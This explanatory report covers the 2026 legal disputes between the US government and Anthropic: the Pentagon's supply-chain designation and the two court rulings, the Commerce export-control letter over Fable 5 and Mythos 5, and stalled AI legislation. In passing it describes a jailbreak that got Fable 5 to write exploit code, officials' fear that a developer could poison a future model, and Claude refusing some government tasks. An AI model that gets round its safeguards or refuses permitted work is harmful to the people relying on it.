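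## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

US military and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, on terms that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, the Trump administration tried to cut it off from every federal agency and from every business that worked with the military. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

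### How the dispute began

The Pentagon had shown no sign of distrusting Anthropic before the dispute, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, whose looser terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

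The two remaining limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov, and could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses." Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

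At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei announced on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

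### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but that agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

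Agencies treated the post as a command, although it was not a formal executive order. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service for agencies. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The Treasury, Homeland Security and several others cut off access within days.

A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that companies doing business with the military could no longer conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' email.

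The paperwork came afterwards. On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, citing two statutes, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Defense contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that full enforcement would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Its own agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. The government gained far more leverage by threatening Anthropic's business with other companies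 than it had as a customer.

### The two supply-chain statutes

Congress passed the older of the two statutes, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because legislators worried that enemies could use a global supply chain to slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The newer statute, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, no court had interpreted either statute before this dispute, and the government was not known to have designated an American company.

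| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Secretary of Defense | Head of a federal agency |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate covered information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required beforehand | Required beforehand, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
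| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the types of purchasing action they allow |
| Whom it affects | Suppliers and subcontractors for national security systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks | Suppliers to the agency, and subcontractors on its work |
| Court review | Federal district court, unless the government has limited disclosure of its decision | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

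Under section 3252, the Secretary must also consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Pentagon regulations further require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Neither statute supports a ban as broad as the one Hegseth had announced. In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Its lawyers said defense contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the section 3252 designation, contractors could also use a general Claude license to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

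Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. It asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn that exclusion. In the Northern District of California, it challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

### The California ruling

Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked all three actions she was reviewing. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other AI suppliers by lawful means. On August 27 she issued a final ruling for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

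Her main ground was the First Amendment, which bars the government from retaliating against protected speech. A company claiming retaliation has to show three things:

- it engaged in protected speech;
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak;
- the speech was a substantial motive for that response.

The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

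Lin found that Anthropic was speaking on a matter of public concern when it explained its limits, even though it was negotiating a contract. Much of her evidence of motive came from the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

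The government's lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the military had worked under the same limits for two years and its officials suggested they might be a security risk only after the disagreement became public.

Officials have more freedom to respond to speech when the government is the speaker's employer or customer. Courts then weigh the speaker's interests against the government's need to run its operations, under a test from the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Pickering v. Board of Education*. The Court extended the test to independent contractors in 1996. Lin thought the test did not apply here because permanently barring a company from all federal work and telling other firms to shun it went well beyond managing contracts. She added that the government would lose even under that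 test, since the ban covered agencies with no role in national security.

She also found that the designation did not meet section 3252's requirements. She read the statute as covering covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had not told Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence under secretary. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

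The government had changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. She also noted that the administration had since discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

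Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. Applying the rule from the 1952 steel seizure case, Lin held that Anthropic's passing references to purchasing laws did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his authority. She did not decide how far a president's power over agencies' purchases extends. She could still stop agencies from carrying out the directive, because she had found that it punished Anthropic for its speech and gave the company no chance to respond first.

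### The D.C. Circuit decision

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI while the United States was in an active military conflict. They weighed that concern against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

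At the hearing on May 19, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao outvoted her on September 25, upholding the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

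Katsas, who wrote the opinion, began by noting that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as needed.

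The case then depended on whether an openly stated restriction could count as a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that this list describes hostile acts. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so neither required a bad motive. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

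Katsas and Rao also rejected the constitutional claims. They held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest them. On the First Amendment claim, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported regulating AI.

Henderson dissented, arguing from the statute's wording and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Many ordinary software licenses restrict what a customer may do, so her objection applies to many companies besides Anthropic.

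CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, agreed with her. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's best answer is that Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, and that in 2018 it wrote "any person" where the 2010 statute has "an adversary."

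### Where the two rulings conflict

The courts were reviewing different orders under different statutes, so the government could lose on section 3252 and win on section 4713 without either court being wrong about the law. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also had to consider a government-wide ban and an order to other companies to stop doing business with Anthropic. She treated the breadth of these actions as a sign of punishment.

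The judges' accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile. In California, the government's main example of Claude refusing a task came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin saw nothing in either incident to suggest sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority asked only whether the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would follow instructions, which is much easier to show than sabotage.

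Both disputes remain open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the court had not ruled by mid-November. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then had that appeal paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still paused when Lin issued her final decision. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, as well as contractors' dealings with the company that are unrelated to their Pentagon work.

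### The case for military control

The government's strongest argument is that letting a supplier forbid something the law allows gives an unelected company executive a say in commanding the armed forces. Voters choose the President, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and officers answer to civilian leaders for following them. Trump and Hegseth both made this argument, but they also made insults that later helped Anthropic in court.

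The limits could also cause delays in an emergency. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer responding to an attack may not have time to make that call. Lin read the leaders' statement as an offer to relax the limits in particular cases, not a demand to approve operations, but a commander would have reason to worry either way.

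Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. AI makes this uncertainty worse because nobody can inspect a model's code and list everything it will refuse to do. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business.

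These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose a different model, but they don't explain as well why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a defense contractor should not use it for civilian work.

### Refusing to buy, excluding a supplier and punishing speech

Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying from it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms. If the Pentagon had let its agreement with Anthropic end and signed with a competitor, Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue. Other developers could then have decided whether military contracts were worth the conditions.

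Excluding a supplier from other companies' contracts requires more authority, because it interferes with business between private parties. The two supply-chain statutes provide some of that authority, but only for work the government is paying for. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity went further, and no statute supported it. He was in much the same position as Truman was when Truman seized the steel mills.

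The First Amendment can also make an otherwise lawful purchasing decision illegal if officials' purpose is to punish speech. During the California case, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional. He would not answer yes or no, and she ruled that it would be unconstitutional.

This limit depends heavily on evidence of motive, so how a president gives an order matters. Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a retaliation claim by federal employee unions because the executive order they challenged had a legitimate security purpose and contained no retaliatory language, despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. Lin distinguished that case because the hostility toward Anthropic was in the directives themselves. A neutral order telling agencies to review their AI suppliers, followed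 by notice to the company and serious consideration of alternatives, would have been much harder to challenge.

A president who wanted stricter AI safety rules could try to use section 4713 against a developer that refused to protect its model weights or allow security testing. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may tamper with a product, so poor security would fit its wording better than Anthropic's contract terms did. The agency would still have to show that exclusion was necessary and that no narrower measure would work. Even if excluded, the developer could keep selling the same model to the public.

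The statute can also work against safety. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not remove two limits it considered necessary for safe use. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the government could exclude a developer for having too few safeguards under a later administration and too many under the next.

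## The export-control letter that took two AI models offline

In June 2026, while Anthropic was contesting its exclusion from Pentagon contracts, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of the company's newest models. Export law applies whether or not a company sells to the government. Commerce did this in a private letter to Anthropic, without a new statute or a general rule for other developers.

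Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

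At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick told the company to apply for a license before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person." Foreign persons included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

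Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models that night for everyone, including Americans, whose use Lutnick had not restricted.

### How a letter can bind one company

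The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it has no expiration date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also proposed the AI reporting rule in 2024, carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations.

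Under the definitions in the U.S. Code (2021), a company exports an item if it

- ships or transmits a commodity, software or technology out of the United States "in any manner"; or
- releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

A release to a foreign person inside the United States is called a "deemed export," because the regulations treat it as an export to that person's home country. If a chip design company in California shows controlled plans to an Indian engineer in the same office, it has exported them to India under these rules. Citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected groups, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons.

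BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items. But some of its regulations also let it require a license by sending a company a notice, known as an is-informed letter. The letter applies the regulation to a particular product or buyer, and from then on, exporting without a license is unlawful. BIS doesn't have to ask for public comment first, because Congress exempted its work under the act from the usual rulemaking requirements.

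Commerce had often used such letters to stop companies from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

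### What the government feared, and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick gave a reason in the letter but no supporting facts. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards.

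Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found the technique. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

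Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

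Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), at least eight could write the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, taking Fable offline did little to keep that ability from Chinese or Russian intelligence.

These were Anthropic's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government's best argument is that Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so officials could reasonably worry that a small gap in the safeguards would lead someone to a larger one and expose much more dangerous abilities.

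The two sides also gave different accounts of the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

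### How Commerce lifted the restrictions

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) quotes the letter's terms, which also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place.

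Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, so the government's intervention changed the product for every customer. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why Commerce needed a worldwide ban.

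Lutnick also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The promise about future releases covered much more than the jailbreak.

Commerce reserved the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to keep its commitments, even if no court could enforce them.

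### The provisions Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 act and concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, concerns foreign military intelligence.

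Section 4817 mentions interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export," which describes Lutnick's letter well. But the section applies these controls to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a good answer under section 744.22(b), but it does not explain how Commerce met the separate requirement in section 4817. The government could argue that interim controls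 would be useless if they had to wait for the full process, but Congress wrote the provision to cover technology already "identified."

Under section 744.22(b), BIS can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But they knew of no precedent for using the section to restrict all foreigners, regardless of their country or purpose.

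Commerce could defend the worldwide scope on practical grounds. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account from another country, and Anthropic had admitted that it could not reliably check nationality. But the ban also covered a Canadian employee of an American customer, and Anthropic could presumably have identified the employer.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

A Fable 5 user types a request and receives an answer while the model stays on a server. Under the 2018 act, Commerce has to show that something it controls left the country or reached a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers have suggested three things that could qualify.

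An export control is easiest to defend when it covers the model's weights, which Rozenshtein calls the clearest fit for export law. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work on the model directly. It might keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Individual answers might also count as controlled technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for exploiting a software flaw might qualify if they help someone develop or use a controlled hacking tool. Anthropic would clearly have released the answer, because the user receives it. But most of what Fable produces, such as a summary of a contract, has nothing to do with hacking. Lutnick also restricted the models, not particular answers.

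Lutnick's letter seems to depend on the broadest theory, that access itself is an export. BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, where it concluded that customers who use software over the internet, without receiving the technology or source code, are not receiving an export. Companies have relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote.

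*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers how Commerce might reply. The department could point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies copy its models' abilities this way. On this view, people given unlimited access eventually get much of the technology.

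The essay finds a weakness in that argument by comparing models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is very hard to follow. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. BIS also said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. Sharing object code is therefore not a deemed export even though someone might reconstruct the source code, and by the same reasoning, a conversation with a model is probably not a deemed export just because someone might distill the model.

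Commerce's theory could also hurt its case, because the regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated. If using Fable means receiving it, Anthropic could argue that it had given the model to the public three days before the letter. Commerce would answer that Anthropic had never published the model itself, but that answer would weaken Commerce's claim that users receive the model.

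In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed the extra authority. Since the bill has not become law, it is only modest evidence of what the 2018 act allows. If a court decided that remote use is not an export, Lutnick would lose the statutory support that puts executive action in Justice Jackson's strongest category.

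### Other laws Commerce could have used

Commerce could have added advanced models to its published list of controlled items. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put some model weights on the list, but in May Trump's Commerce Department said it would rescind it. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category on the list, with technical thresholds that any developer could check. That would treat companies equally, but it would not settle whether access to a model counts as an export.

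The 2018 act also lets the president control what Americans do in relation to foreign military intelligence services, even when nothing is exported. This power would suit a case in which a company knowingly served such a customer, but it would be a weak basis for cutting off hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

Sanctions law is better suited to online services. The Treasury Department already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to prohibit some cloud services for Russia. But the act protects the exchange of "informational materials," which might include a model's answers, and the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision made broad new uses of the law riskier.

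The Harvard essay treats that protection as a limit the export regulations lack. But section 4817 of the 2018 act, which Lutnick cited, also bars the Commerce Secretary from using it to control anything the sanctions law protects. Commerce could try to avoid that limit by relying on section 744.22(b) alone.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether he had followed the required process and what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. That day, Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that the administration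 had still given no official explanation.

Testifying in July, Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the issue with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." He said Commerce had evaluated the risk, and he identified the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses models. Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

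Representative Ami Bera of California asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools" it could use if they did not follow the June 2026 order's voluntary process for reviewing new models. Critics had already called the arrangement an unofficial licensing system.

Anthropic complied and negotiated, while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged the letter in court. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington, D.C., on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under both the 2018 act and the sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments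 on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the letter.

Legion would have had difficulty suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. It lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained, but Congress exempted most actions under the 2018 act from those provisions, as the text on FindLaw shows. A challenger can still argue that officials went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. The first argument is hard to win, and Anthropic later lost a similar claim before Judge Lin.

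Anthropic might have had a better case under the First Amendment. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government did not plan to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Commerce could cite Amazon's findings, and would have argued that it would have acted on them whichever company made the model.

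### Export controls as a way to bind AI developers

Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, faster than any of the contract rules. GSA took more than seven months to get from its first draft AI clause to a mandatory one. The letter also affected Anthropic's whole market for the two models, whereas losing federal contracts would have cost the company a small fraction of its revenue.

The letter stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked citizenship could keep serving Americans under the same restriction. Export law also gives the Commerce Department no direct power over how a company trains a model or uses it internally, except where foreign employees are involved. A president worried about an accident during training, or about misuse by Americans, would need another legal authority.

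The act also lets Commerce attach conditions to export licenses, which gives a president another option. Commerce could refuse to license a model for foreign users until the developer had protected its weights and let outside experts test it. A developer that wanted foreign customers would have to meet these conditions, and it would probably apply the same protections to the version it sold at home. This would come close to a binding safety rule without new legislation, but for models that people use over the internet, it would work only if giving access counts as an export.

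The secrecy makes it hard for other developers to learn from the case. The public saw the June 12 letter only because reporters obtained copies, and Commerce has not said what level of risk would lead it to send another. The act's statement of policy calls for a "transparent, predictable, and timely" system and requires officials to use their powers to further that goal and the act's others. Truman, by contrast, published his 1948 order, and the Fahy Committee published its findings.

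The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes that the sudden loss of the models also reportedly led other countries to renew their efforts to rely less on American technology. If foreign customers move to Chinese models, Commerce will have less control over the technology they use.

Without a ruling, nobody knows whether Commerce could win a contested case, how much evidence of risk a court would require, or whether a letter can cover allied countries under a rule about hostile intelligence services. A developer that receives the next letter could refuse to comply and rely on BIS's old advisory opinions, but it would risk criminal penalties if a court disagreed. It could also comply and sue, but Commerce could end the case by withdrawing the letter, as it did in Legion's case before a judge could rule.

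## Stalled bills, voluntary review and the White House accord

Several bills in Congress would bind frontier developers directly, without requiring a president to rely on an export or purchasing law. Congress had passed none of them as of early December 2026. Its clearest decision on AI concerned state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and a later version tied the ban to federal broadband grants. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

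### Bills on frontier AI

The broadest House proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft, released in June 2026, would have overridden some state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its first cosponsors. The bill would give larger developers more duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

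In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) surveyed the main proposals and found that none seemed to have enough support to pass.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Require public risk plans, independent audits and incident reports; override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced in July |
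| Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of human control | No floor vote |
| Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | No floor vote |
| Sens. Warner (D) and Schatz (D) | Create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards | Blocked on September 29 |
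| Sens. Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D), with Cruz (R) | Address catastrophic risks | Text not yet released |

On the day of the White House accord, Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. It would also have required them to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz of Texas did. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal answer to the growing variety of state laws.

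Cruz's objection is very weak evidence of what a majority of senators wanted, so a president who imposed similar duties by order could fairly argue that Congress had not rejected them.

### Executive Order 14365 and state laws

The 99 to 1 vote is a bigger problem for a president who wants to override state AI laws. Trump still targeted those laws in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025.

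Trump could not cancel state AI laws himself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and federal laws override conflicting state law, and courts extend this to regulations that an agency issues under a statute. A president's instructions to his own officials do not have that effect, so Trump had to look for officials who could put pressure on the states in other ways.

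The Attorney General's new task force was to challenge state laws in court. Bullock expected it to have trouble finding strong cases. Its main constitutional argument would rest on the dormant commerce clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over trade between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such challenges generally fail unless a state favors its own businesses over outsiders. State AI safety laws usually treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike.

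A second test comes from an older Supreme Court case about a rule that Arizona cantaloupes had to be packed in Arizona. A state law can fail this test if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To strike down an AI law on this ground, a judge would have to decide that the law did little for safety, and Bullock thought judges would leave that question to legislators.

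Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national transparency standard for AI that would displace state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws. A federal regulation can override state law only if a statute gives the agency authority over the subject.

Bullock expected the threat of withheld grants to have the most effect. The threat applied to part of a $42.45 billion broadband program that Congress created in 2021. States were likely to have more than $21 billion of that money left over after building their networks. Small conservative states with many rural residents need the money and might drop their AI bills to keep it, while California and New York could afford to lose it.

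Trump's threat to withhold broadband money from states over their AI laws is legally weak because Congress considered such a condition and voted to remove it. Trump needed to make the threat for the same reason. A state that lost its money could cite that vote and argue that Trump was acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

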